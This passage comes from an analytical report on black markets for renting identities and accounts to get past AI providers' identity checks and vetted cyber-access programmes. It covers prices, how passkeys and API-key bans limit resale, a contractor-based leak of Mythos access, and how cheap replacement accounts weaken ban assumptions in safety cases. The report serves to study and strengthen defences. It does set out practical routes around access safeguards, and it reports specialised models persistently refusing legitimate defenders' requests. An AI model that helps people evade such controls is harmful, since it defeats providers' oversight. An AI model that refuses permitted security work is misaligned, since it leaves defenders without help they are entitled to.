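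OpenAI may also ask about the applicant's organisation, its experience in security and the work it wants to do. It then reviews the application, and approval is not automatic, even for a company with a large contract. These questions should hinder recruiters who hire building workers and villagers to pass identity checks, because they would have to invent a career for each person that would convince a reviewer.

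A buyer might look for a genuine security professional instead. There seem to be no published prices for this, but the professional has far more to lose. An engineer who earns $120,000 a year and sees a 5% chance of losing a year's pay for lending out their account should want at least $6,000, over 100 times the roughly $56 that Russians pay to have someone pass Claude's check. People between jobs and independent researchers might accept less, because they have no employer to dismiss them.

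OpenAI may examine an organisation's business instead of checking each employee's identity. An administrator has to submit the application, and the organisation's owners then decide which staff get access. Hiring someone to pass a face check doesn't help an applicant here. An applicant could use a shell company, but would have to explain what security work the company did and for whom, which is harder than providing a registration number.

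An employee of an approved company can run requests for an outsider much more easily, because the company has already switched on their access and they don't need a false story to get it. OpenAI sees an approved user doing what looks like the firm's usual work. The firm may be better placed to notice, because it knows who its clients are and what the employee is supposed to be doing.

A client could also deceive a security firm by lying about owning a network. OpenAI allows members to test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, but the firm's staff could break this rule and help an attacker without knowing it. OpenAI's checks on the firm can't prevent this, so the firm has to verify its clients itself.

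### What a hardware passkey protects

OpenAI had already announced that members would need log-in methods resistant to phishing (tricking people into giving away their passwords) from 1 June, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*. From 1 September, it required individual members to use a hardware-backed passkey, but gave existing members until 1 October to comply.

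A passkey replaces the password with a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key stays inside a small physical device, and OpenAI keeps the public one. At log-in, OpenAI's website sends a random message, the device signs it with the private key, and the website uses the public key to check the signature. The private key never travels over the internet, so a fake log-in page can't steal it. OpenAI checks the device's model when a member registers it. OpenAI doesn't count passkeys saved on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager towards this requirement.

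The passkey should be very effective against thieves, who could otherwise steal a researcher's password and use the researcher's approval without paying anybody. A dishonest member would also find it harder to sell the same log-in details to many strangers, because the device holding the passkey can be in only one place at a time.

A willing holder can still hand over the device, or keep it and type the buyer's requests. Keeping it is safer for the holder, who can see what the buyer is doing and can stop at any time. It also costs the buyer more, because they pay for the holder's time as well as the use of a name. At $60 an hour, two hours of typing requests would cost the buyer $120 a day.

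The rule applies only to individuals. Organisations follow a separate process, which for GPT-6 Cyber includes a list of network addresses from which OpenAI will accept API requests. The list should stop an outsider from using a stolen API key on another network, but an employee on an approved network could still pass the model's answers to someone outside.

OpenAI also forbids members to resell access or pass other people's requests through it, as transfer stations do. An approved firm that did this would risk losing its access, and probably its customers. OpenAI warned in April that it can see less about who the user is and what the requests are for when they come through another company's platform, or when a customer has arranged for OpenAI to keep no data. Daybreak approval doesn't include a no-data arrangement, so OpenAI will usually have records to examine if it becomes suspicious.

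### Misuse that OpenAI still expects

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that "these measures are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", but argues that they reduce the risk when combined with OpenAI's other safeguards, which include monitoring.

Those safeguards also affect what a rented account is worth, because a buyer could instead try to trick the public model into helping, known as jailbreaking. In September OpenAI reported that its Astra model refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter refusals and wider monitoring to accounts it considers risky.

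If someone could get the same help by jailbreaking the public model for $1,000 worth of time and banned accounts, they would have no reason to pay a security engineer $6,000 for the use of a vetted account. Better safeguards on the public model make jailbreaking more expensive, so more people who want forbidden help may try to rent a vetted account. OpenAI would then need to strengthen its vetting too.

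### A hardened network for $168

On 1 December 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published a test of what OpenAI's strongest models can do without their safeguards. The institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger defences than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

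Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said they had expected the network to withstand attack for much longer.

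A real company would usually be harder to attack than the test network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards against hacking, while Red members get fewer refusals but still face some safeguards. The result is therefore the most a rented Red account could offer, and the real figure is probably lower.

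Even so, at $168 the model is no longer a significant expense for a criminal. Most of the cost of an attack would come from getting access. If access cost $6,000 and the buyer attacked ten networks at the median price, the total would be $7,680, or $768 per network. If OpenAI closed the account after the first attack, that one network would have cost $6,168.

Closing accounts quickly helps more here than against a buyer who needs only one answer. The median attack lasted more than 15 hours, and the model sends requests throughout, so OpenAI has time to notice an attack and interrupt it. Ten attacks in a row would take over six days. A buyer could finish sooner by running them at the same time, but that would be easier to notice.

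OpenAI gives individual applicants the least access to the models that succeeded. Blue members generally use GPT-6 Astra with ordinary safeguards, although those who belong to a Red-approved organisation can get fewer refusals. Everyone needs Red for GPT-6.2 Astra. As long as OpenAI maintains that division, the cheapest kind of stand-in can't unlock the capabilities the institute tested.

### Who gets Mythos

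Anthropic began with a much shorter list, giving Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, to about 50 organisations in April 2026 under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reports that the partners had to meet Anthropic's security criteria and that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Individuals could not join by showing a passport, so an ordinary stand-in could not get access for someone else by passing an identity check.

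Anthropic said in June that a wider release would need very strong safeguards against misuse, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. That same month it released Fable 5 to the public with some safeguards, as South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reported. It kept Mythos 5 for selected customers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* described offering that model through Claude Security, a product for security teams.

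On 6 October Anthropic merged its schemes into a Cyber Verification Program with three levels: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. All three include Mythos models, but with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's public models block most security work. Independent researchers, maintainers of open-source software and people who earn rewards for reporting bugs can apply for Defense Access, according to Anthropic's help page. The other two levels are for organisations.

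Anthropic now lets individuals apply for a model that it gave to only 50 organisations in April. OpenAI is stricter about its specialised models, which individuals generally can't get. A stand-in with a plausible record of finding bugs might therefore be worth more to a buyer seeking access to Anthropic's models than to one seeking access to OpenAI's, depending on how much Anthropic's Defense Access still blocks. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to attacks, while testing a network by breaking into it requires Red Team Access, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum.

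According to the forum summary, Anthropic must also be able to keep members' data, and Defense Access members have to adopt phishing-resistant log-ins and stop using API keys by 15 December. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use an account. A member can easily send a copy to a stranger, who can put it on a server that takes requests from hundreds of customers. Banning API keys should therefore hinder resale more than requiring hardware passkeys does, though a member could still do the work by hand for one buyer.

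Vetted customers don't pay extra for their access. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, an entry in a software directory, lists the same price for Mythos 5.2 as for the public Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and says that Anthropic describes them as one model with different safeguards. Someone renting access from a vetted customer would be paying to avoid the public model's safeguards, for which Anthropic itself charges nothing extra.

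### A contractor on launch day

Outsiders got into Mythos Preview without renting anyone's identity. A small group that met on the chat service Discord gained access on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. The group used that person's access and leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was.

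The group had used the model continuously since its release and still had access when Bloomberg reported the story later in April. It had apparently not carried out any cyberattacks. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling reporters that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Anthropic had found no sign that its core systems were affected.

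Vetting the 50 partners more carefully would have made no difference, because the access came through a supplier. A selfie at log-in might not have helped either, if the contractor's employee was willing to take it. Anthropic needed to limit what its suppliers' staff could access, and to detect requests from anyone other than the 50 partners allowed to use the model.

As the programme grows, more people have some kind of access. If each of 200 partners gave 20 employees access, 4,000 people could lend or leak it, not counting suppliers, and it would take only one who was careless, disloyal or short of money. No similar reports have emerged of a stand-in passing the checks for Daybreak or Anthropic's programme, but this is only mildly reassuring because a successful stand-in would look like any other approved member.

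### Defenders who get refused

The restrictions have been a nuisance to the people they are meant to serve. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders met high refusal rates from all the leading models. Approval didn't always solve the problem. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the specialised predecessor to GPT-5.6-Cyber, answered only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, and researchers with access to it complained of persistent refusals.

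These complaints are about models that refused to help. OpenAI's help pages don't give the number of applicants it rejects. According to those pages, support staff can't overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. Even with years of published work, an independent researcher who tests networks for a living can't apply for Red unless they work through an approved organisation.

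OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected and told their owners to apply again, without promising approval. It apologised, but did not say whether the fault had let people pass who should have failed. Losing access for even a few days could be serious for a researcher who is investigating an attack.

SpecterOps, which had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, said the model finished work in under a day that earlier models had not managed in weeks of occasional effort. A researcher whom OpenAI rejects doesn't get that help, and may turn to another company's model or to one they can download and run themselves. OpenAI predicted in February that many downloadable models would soon be good at this kind of work. An attacker who can download one doesn't need someone else to pass an identity check for them.

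## How the seven cases compare on price, throughput and adaptation

Solving a CAPTCHA is the cheapest case, at about a tenth of a cent, while OpenAI's vetted accounts have no published price. World ID and Idena have separate rows in the table because their operators hired people in different ways. The table prices courier accounts by monthly rent and resold Claude access as a share of Anthropic's official price, because those sellers don't charge per check passed.

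| Case | What the check tests | Price per pass | Throughput or supply | Account lifetime | How sellers adapted | How defenders replied | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHAs | a human is present | 0.1 to 0.4 cents | 27 to 41 a second at the largest service in 2010 | not applicable | learned new puzzles within weeks, added AI | new puzzles, risk scores | controlled purchases in 2010, advertised prices since |
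| Phone codes | control of a phone number | 8 cents (Russia), 26 cents (US), $4.93 (Japan) | millions of codes in stock | about 26 days for Google accounts in 2014 | new carriers, infected phones | limits per number, SIM card rules | market index, controlled purchases |
| World ID | a unique person | $20 to $71 | 400 to 500 a day from one reseller | unknown | took hired workers to the Orbs | face checks at log-in, ID resets | advertised prices, one interview |
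| Idena | a unique person, every one to three weeks | 36 cents to $1.09 a session, assuming local wages | 23 operators with about 40% of all accounts | until someone stops attending | hired people for each session | larger rewards for larger stakes | public ledger, assumed wages |
| Bank and gig-work accounts | a particular person | $115 to $185 a month for a courier account | over 22,000 British mule cases in 2025 | unknown | offered renters help with selfie checks | repeated selfies, shared fraud records | advertised prices, industry records |
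| Resold Claude | location and payment, sometimes identity | usually 10% to 30% of the official token price | over 20,000 accounts in one network | unknown | pooled accounts, created shell companies | ownership rule, account closures | advertised prices, interviews |
| Claude's identity check | a particular person | $49 to $62 in Russia | unknown | unknown | recruited people from supported countries | closures after verification | single report |
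| OpenAI's vetted access | a person or organisation, sometimes a good reason | none published | one account or organisation per person | unknown | no known cases | hardware passkeys, review of applications | no market data |

### How far to trust the prices

The best evidence of a price is a controlled purchase, in which researchers buy the product and count how often it works. A market index covers many more sellers but mostly records asking prices. An advertisement shows only the price someone hoped to get, and a single report may rest on one conversation.

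The evidence is weaker for the more expensive services. Researchers have bought CAPTCHA answers, phone codes, and Twitter and Google accounts, but nobody appears to have published a controlled purchase of a stand-in for Claude's check. The Russian price comes from one Telegram channel, and Antipov doesn't report how many people have used the service or how intermediaries split the fee with the workers. In the one attempt to buy a data-labelling account, AlgorithmWatch's reporters paid $100 and got nothing, so real prices for the more expensive services could be well above the advertised ones.

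The Russian and Chinese prices for Claude both suggest that an identity costs tens of dollars, but they don't support a more precise estimate. The Russian price of 4,000 to 5,000 roubles came to $49 to $62 at the official exchange rates that BFM.ru showed on 29 October 2026. The cheapest Chinese account in an Indonesian's name cost 350 yuan, which was $52 at the same rates, or about $32 without the subscription it probably includes.

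Published prices also cover only sellers who want strangers as customers. Motoyama and colleagues found that one CAPTCHA service in 2010 admitted only visitors who could type the Russian prime minister's name in Cyrillic. Dek told the University of Cambridge that states often run influence campaigns on their own closed systems, though he suspects they still outsource some work to smaller sellers.

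### Twenty thousand accounts under three gates

Suppose an operator wants 20,000 accounts, about the size of the network Anthropic described in February. The stand-in price below is an illustrative $50, near the bottom of the Russian range.

| Gate | Price per pass | Cost of 20,000 passes | Cost per year if accounts last 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | $0.001 | $20 | about $240 |
| American phone code | $0.26 | $5,200 | about $63,000 |
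| Stand-in | $50 | $1 million | about $12.2 million |

The operator pays the middle figure again every time the provider closes all the accounts and the operator replaces them.

These sums hold only if every pass works. The phone codes would cost nearly $25,000 from the seller whose codes verified American Facebook accounts in only 21% of attempts, unless that seller gave refunds. If half the stand-ins failed, the operator would pay $2 million.

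Bulk buying, however, would lower the cost. The $50 is the retail price one customer pays an intermediary for one check. An operator who needed 20,000 would probably employ recruiters directly, as the World ID reseller Allen did in Kenya. At his later costs of $9 to $12 per account, 20,000 stand-ins would cost $180,000 to $240,000. If Anthropic checked only one account in ten, the total would fall to $100,000 even at the retail price.

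Recruiting people quickly enough may be a bigger difficulty for the operator than money. The largest CAPTCHA service of 2010 could have solved 20,000 puzzles in 8 to 12 minutes, and the University of Cambridge found that sellers keep millions of phone codes available for Britain and the United States. But Allen's five teams, at 400 to 500 people a day, would have needed 40 to 50 days to supply 20,000 people, and by then the provider would have closed many of the first accounts.

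Closures also limit how many accounts can be open at once. However long they recruit, teams that add 400 to 500 accounts a day could keep 12,000 to 15,000 open if each lasts 30 days, but only 1,200 to 1,500 if the provider closes them after three days. Recruiters for Claude's check may work faster because they don't have to bring people to an Orb, but nobody has reported how many they sign up.

### What the markets have in common

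Sellers often appeared about a month after a new check, as with Microsoft's cat-and-dog puzzle in 2009, Anthropic's identity check in April 2026 and the wave of checks on Russian users in October 2026. That is the time to the first report of a seller, so some may have started sooner.

In established markets, specialists divide the work among themselves, as in the CAPTCHA business and the supply chain that Qian (2026) describes for Claude. But Allen organised recruitment and sales himself, and many couriers rent out their accounts without an intermediary. Specialists seem to take over when there are enough regular customers to support them.

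Most of the people hired live in places where wages are low, or have migrated from them. They have little bargaining power because so many others could do the job. On the freelancers' forums that Motoyama and colleagues studied, people seeking CAPTCHA work greatly outnumbered the offers.

Gig work and data labelling reverse this relationship. Account owners in these markets have a legal status or an address that buyers can't easily get elsewhere, so they can charge much more than a villager whose passport is interchangeable with millions of others.

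As checks became stricter, sellers moved from offering a few seconds of someone's anonymous typing to offering the use of someone's identity, with a document and a face that stay on file. Some sellers avoid paying anyone. Motoyama and colleagues suggested in 2010 that phone checks might lead criminals to make money from infected smartphones, and Trend Micro later found a service that did this.

### Puzzles, phone numbers and faces

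Software can replace the person who solves a puzzle, but it isn't always cheaper. Wang and colleagues put the cost of a general-purpose AI model at under 10 cents per solved CAPTCHA for the easy types, and 10 to 100 times as much for the six hardest. Human services charge 0.1 to 0.4 cents. If the model's actual cost is near 10 cents, human workers cost far less, which may help explain why sellers still employ them alongside cheaper specialised programs.

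A phone number is harder to automate, but sellers can reuse it on other platforms, just as they can reuse a face. When a service closes the account, a farm can replace the SIM card for a few dollars, but if the service searches for duplicate faces, the recruiter has to find another person. If Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, lets one person verify several accounts, the operator in the example would need far fewer than 20,000 people.

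An identity check also gives the provider a record to re-examine, since a passport on file can conflict with what the account does later. A website has little reason to look again at a CAPTCHA answer it has accepted. Antipov points out that Anthropic's regional policy, in force since 12 November 2026, applies to anyone physically in an unsupported country, whatever documents they hold. Anthropic's list of supported countries includes Uzbekistan but not Russia, so an Uzbek builder's passport may satisfy the check, but Anthropic can still close the account because someone is using it in Moscow.

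### Does a stricter gate only create a market?

Qian argues that each control Anthropic added, from blocking Chinese connections to requiring a live selfie, led to a new layer of services for getting round it. In her view, blocking access makes it more expensive, so anyone who can make it cheaper again can profit. The table largely supports her, since only OpenAI's vetted access has no visible sellers, and its programme for security work is just ten months old.

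The history of Gmail accounts suggests that ten months may be too short to judge. Accounts typically sold for $8 per thousand before Google began asking some new users for a phone code. Motoyama and colleagues then heard that the accounts had become hard to find at any price. By 2014 other researchers could again buy phone-verified Google accounts, for $85 to $500 per thousand, or 11 to 63 times the old price. A buyer who earned two cents from each account would have made a profit before the phone check and a loss after it, so the check made some uses of the accounts unprofitable as well as creating work for intermediaries.

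How much a stricter check raises the price varies widely. In the 20,000-account example, phone codes cost 260 times as much as CAPTCHAs, and stand-ins cost 192 times as much as phone codes, but those ratios depend heavily on the prices chosen. Allen at first spent only $6 to $7 on an account that had passed an iris scan, little more than the $4.93 average for a Japanese phone code. Confirming an email address raised the price of a Twitter account only from 3 cents to 4.7 cents.

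The price of using Claude has also risen much less than the price of passing its checks. In 2025, before the identity check, Qian found an official Claude Pro account on sale for 199 yuan a month (*How to Use Banned US Models in China*, ChinaTalk). The cheapest account in an Indonesian's name now costs 350 yuan, or 76% more. The two advertisements come from different sellers and may include different extras, so the check may not account for the whole increase.

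Prices may not have risen for people who buy from transfer stations. ChinaTalk put the usual discount in 2025 at 70% to 90%, and Qian reported the same range in May 2026, after Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies and begun checking identities. The checks were only a month old then, but the October report of tokens selling at a tenth of the official price does not suggest that the discount has shrunk since.

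Qian's argument and the steep rise in price both apply to an operator who needs a separate verified account for every use, such as one collecting a free trial on each of 20,000 accounts. Sellers will supply the stand-ins, but at $50 each, the operator loses money on any trial worth less. A programmer who shares a pool of accounts can also find sellers, but avoids the steep price. Vetted security accounts may cost thousands of dollars and have hardly anyone willing to sell them.

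## What the prices imply for tiered access

These prices matter less to buyers who expect to get more from an account. Paying $50 for a stand-in would ruin a click farm and cost a reseller of Claude about five days' income, but it would hardly matter to someone planning a serious crime.

### When account closures ruin a bulk operator

A bulk operator loses money if the provider closes accounts before they earn back their setup cost. An account that costs F to set up and earns v a day has to last F / v days to break even.

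The table shows how long an account has to last before each of three businesses breaks even. A click farm sells 20 likes a day from each account, at a tenth of a cent each. A credit seller resells the $5 of free credit on a new API account for 71 cents. A subscription reseller buys a $200 Claude plan, gets tokens worth $2,000 a month out of it and sells them at 14 cents on the dollar, for $280 a month. The $12 price for a stand-in applies to operators who recruit people themselves, as Allen did in Kenya.

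| Business | Earnings per account | Phone code at 26 cents | Stand-in at $12 | Stand-in at $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click farm | 2 cents a day | 13 days | 600 days | 2,500 days |
| Credit seller | 71 cents, once | profitable immediately | never | never |
| Subscription reseller | $9.33 a day | 22 days | 23 days | 27 days |

An identity check on every account would put the click farm and the credit seller out of business. The subscription reseller would probably survive, because most of its cost is the $200 plan and the check would delay break-even by at most five days. If Anthropic closed each of the reseller's accounts within three weeks and refunded nothing, the reseller would lose money even without an identity check.

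The result depends heavily on the resale price. At 10 cents on the dollar, the price reported in October, the same plan would bring in $200 a month, which leaves nothing to pay a stand-in. Resellers are evidently still in business at that price, so they may be getting more tokens out of each plan, paying with stolen cards, or selling their customers' conversations.

AI companies that copy Claude's answers can afford much more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Alibaba operation that peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account each day. At that rate, if each account had required paying a stand-in $50 and had lasted only three days, the stand-ins would have added about 2 cents to the cost of each exchange. At Fable 5.2's official price, 2 cents buys 500 tokens of output, or a few paragraphs.

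When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Hiring 5,000 new stand-ins at the retail price would cost $250,000, which Alibaba could easily pay. Finding that many people would take longer than switching to existing accounts, so bans hurt such an operation most if the provider also finds the spare accounts.

### What an excluded user would pay

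A student in Moscow or a programmer in Beijing can also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without an account. Many of these models are free apart from the cost of the computer, so the price these users will pay for Claude depends on how much better it is than the free alternatives.

Let V be the extra value of the paid model per month, c the subscription, F the price of the stand-in and T the number of months the account lasts. Renting an identity is worthwhile if:

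(V − c) × T > F

Suppose the student would pay up to $25 a month for Claude's advantage over a free model. After the $20 subscription, that leaves $5 a month, so a $56 verification pays off only if the account lasts more than 11 months. A programmer who gains $300 a month from a $200 plan has $100 a month left and recovers the $56 in 17 days. The check keeps out the student but not the programmer, although neither is dangerous.

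As free models improve, V falls, and fewer people will pay to get past a check. Qian estimated that Chinese models were six to nine months behind American ones, which helps explain why the trade in Claude accounts persists. If the gap closed, much of the demand would disappear without any effort by Anthropic.

Keeping out ordinary users does little for safety in itself, and it may make dangerous users harder to find. People Anthropic refuses can go to a transfer station, where their harmless requests help hide the requests of dangerous users.

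### A buyer with one harmful purpose

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) considers a novice attacker with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A $56 verification would take less than 0.2% of $30,000. Even a vetted security account would take only a fifth, at the $6,000 price estimated earlier from an engineer's risk of losing a job.

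A check may still delay this buyer, leave a trail, create witnesses or scare the buyer off. It may also make it harder for the buyer to continue the misuse after the provider notices it.

The delay can be short, because shops in China sell ready-to-use accounts. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The operator was back "within days", according to Anthropic, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, but someone who did could presumably have regained access just as fast.

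The passport used in an identity check identifies the stand-in. Other evidence may help trace the account further. Anthropic, for example, linked one reseller to a banned account farm because both had logged in through the same proxy servers. But this exposed the reseller, who had more than a dozen customers. One of those customers had used Claude to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.

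The risk of being identified by a witness grows with the number of accounts a buyer needs. If each purchase carried a 2% chance that the intermediary or the stand-in would later lead the police to the buyer, someone who had to buy 20 accounts would run a risk of about 33%. The risk would be lower if one intermediary supplied them all. Fear of being identified may deter some people, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

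In the biology cases that Anthropic describes, screening requests did more than checking identities. Classifiers, the programs that screen requests, work the same way whoever's name is on the account. The virologists' platform came to light after a classifier blocked a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals, but classifiers on the stronger models confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models.

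### How a safety case should count an identity check

A safety case can rest on a model's lack of dangerous abilities. Once the model has them, the developer has to show that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Clymer and colleagues work through such an argument for an imaginary developer whose safeguards include refusals, classifiers, KYC checks and account bans.

In this scheme, the developer pays a red team to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long this takes. Experts estimate how many people might attempt a real attack, how long they would persist and how likely they would be to succeed. A mathematical model combines these figures into an estimate of the harm the AI adds.

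Constant bans would interrupt the red team, so Clymer and colleagues measure the effect of bans separately. In the main test, the developer leaves the testers' accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty for each ban. A second red team tries to get past the KYC checks, and its results determine the size of the penalty. Experts then adjust the penalty for illegal methods that the testers can't use. The value of an identity check in this scheme is the time it adds to each ban.

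Let r be the number of harmful requests an attacker needs answered, Q the number they would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) the extra time they spend evading the safeguards. The attack takes:

r / Q + E(r)

Suppose an attack needs 200 answers and the attacker can use five a day, so using them all takes 40 days. Getting past the refusals takes another 20 days. The developer bans the account after every ten answers, which makes 20 bans, and under the safety case's assumptions each ban delays the attacker by three days. The whole attack then takes 120 days, half of which the attacker spends replacing accounts.

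Now suppose the attacker can buy a verified account for $56 after two hours of searching. Someone who earns $20 an hour has to work 2.8 hours to pay for it, so each ban costs 4.8 hours. Counting eight-hour days, the attack takes:

| How the attacker replaces a banned account | Time for 20 bans | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| As the safety case assumes | 60 days | 120 days |
| Buys accounts, half of which fail | 24 days | 84 days |
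| Buys accounts that all work | 12 days | 72 days |
| Uses a transfer station | almost none | about 60 days |

Twenty working accounts would cost $1,120, less than 4% of the novice's budget. If experts thought that 5% of would-be attackers would persist for 120 days and 15% would persist for 72, they would expect three times as many people to finish a 72-day attack as a 120-day one. That increase would put a developer with only a twofold safety margin over its own risk limit, even though its refusals and classifiers worked as well as before.

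The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is more general. It distinguishes access safeguards, which stop an attacker from reaching the system, from system safeguards, which stop someone with access from getting harmful help, and maintenance safeguards, which keep both working. An identity check is an access safeguard. The institute asks developers to state which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming, though its summary doesn't mention bans or replacement accounts. For example, a developer could state and test the assumption that a novice with $30,000 needs three days to replace a banned account.

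The institute also recommends regular reassessment, whereas Clymer and colleagues suggest that bans need testing only once for each set of KYC measures. The price of phone-verified Google accounts fell sharply while Google's check stayed the same, which suggests that one test is not enough. Clymer and colleagues give their imaginary developer a month to respond to rising risk, so it would make sense to check the price of replacement accounts at least monthly.

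A safety case should also be based on the cheapest way to get access, which may bypass the identity check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure in August that, for eleven months, about 50,000 people who tested and rated its models for outside vendors had access without the biological classifiers. Many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job as a red-teamer at one of them, and would then have been paid a wage instead of paying for a stand-in.

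### No published price in the safety frameworks

No developer's published safety framework is known to give an assumed price for a replacement account. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found that Anthropic's framework called for monitoring and trusted users but described these as broad outcomes, without measurable protocols. It also found that OpenAI's framework gave only examples of safeguards against malicious users.

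Either company may have a private estimate. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to judge the likelihood of severe harm with threat models that take its safeguards into account, which is hard to do without some idea of how easily people get round them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic recommends that developers of the most dangerous biological capabilities make "a strong argument" that their products won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. This standard is demanding but doesn't include any prices.

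*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines the frameworks of twelve companies and notes that new laws increasingly use them to hold developers to account. That makes the omission more serious, because outsiders can't check a claim about account bans without knowing what the developer assumes a new account costs. OpenAI could add its assumed cost to the next version of its framework, which it was preparing in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

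### Making identities harder to rent

Developers could try to make stand-ins scarcer by sharing their records. A joint search for duplicate faces would limit each stand-in to one account in total, instead of one at each company. DoorDash blocks many removed couriers who try to return, and British companies share fraud records through Cifas. Persona already runs checks for both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could search for duplicates across both if the law and its contracts allowed it.

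A joint search needs a large database of faces, and false matches become more likely as the database grows. Suppose it holds 10 million faces and the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a billion comparisons. An honest applicant then has about a 1% chance of matching somebody else, and a million honest applicants would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Staff would have to review these by hand or turn honest people away from every company at once. A buyer with one harmful purpose could still hire a stand-in who had never verified an account before, and the search would miss that person.

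Repeated checks would particularly hurt recruiters who travel to find stand-ins. The motorcyclist in the Sumatra story could not easily go back every month. A recruiter might pay each stand-in $5 for a monthly selfie by phone, but for 20,000 accounts this would cost $100,000 a month and require staying in touch with 20,000 people. Repeated checks are less effective when the account owner lives nearby, as with the British delivery apps, where an owner who earns £40 a week will gladly take a selfie every day. The checks would also interrupt honest users' work, and a program running overnight would stop until somebody woke up.

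Limiting each identity's usage would hinder some copying operations far more than others. Anthropic found that the Chinese AI company Zhipu rotated through 273 accounts to send 770,609 exchanges through its copying system in ten days, or about 282 per account per day. A limit of 100 a day would have forced Zhipu to find nearly 500 more accounts. Moonshot, by contrast, spread almost 300,000 requests over 5,380 accounts in ten days, or fewer than six per account per day. A limit strict enough to stop that would make Claude useless to anyone who works with it all day.

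Reviewing an applicant's purpose would stop most of today's stand-ins, but it works less well against real scientists. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's report worked in what the company calls a credible institutional context. Anthropic also cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive science, so even an honest answer about their purpose would have been wrong.

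Purpose review is slow and favours people with well-known employers. It may also exclude whole countries, because reviewers can't check institutions there or don't trust the governments. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI is tightening its limits on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions along with its passkey rule. A security researcher in an excluded country has to defend the same kinds of network with weaker tools.

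Punishing people who lend their identity can reduce supply, as Russia's ban on registering accounts for others did, but people in Britain still become money mules despite the threat of prison. A stand-in who earned a few dollars and misunderstood the job would be a poor target for prosecution. Intermediaries keep most of the money, arrange many accounts and know what they are selling, so punishing them should deter more fraud and do less harm to people who are already poor.

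Test purchases would show whether the other measures work, though they would not stop anyone from renting an identity. When researchers bought Twitter accounts after the mass suspension, they found a shortage that advertised prices did not reflect. Clymer and colleagues similarly propose that the developer buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay.

Twenty test purchases a month at $56 each would cost $1,120. If ten worked, the true success rate would probably be between 30% and 70%, which is imprecise but a much better guide than an advertisement. But the money would support the trade, and each purchase would use a real person's face and passport. The developer would need legal advice before buying. It could limit the harm by closing each account, deleting the images and not banning the stand-in.

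Stricter enforcement means more mistakes. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or nearly 11% of those appealed. In the previous half-year, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed only 1,700 bans, or about 3%. These figures cover bans for every reason, so they don't show how many resulted from identity checks. They probably also understate the mistakes, because some wrongly banned people will have given up or gone elsewhere instead of appealing.

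### Models that need no account

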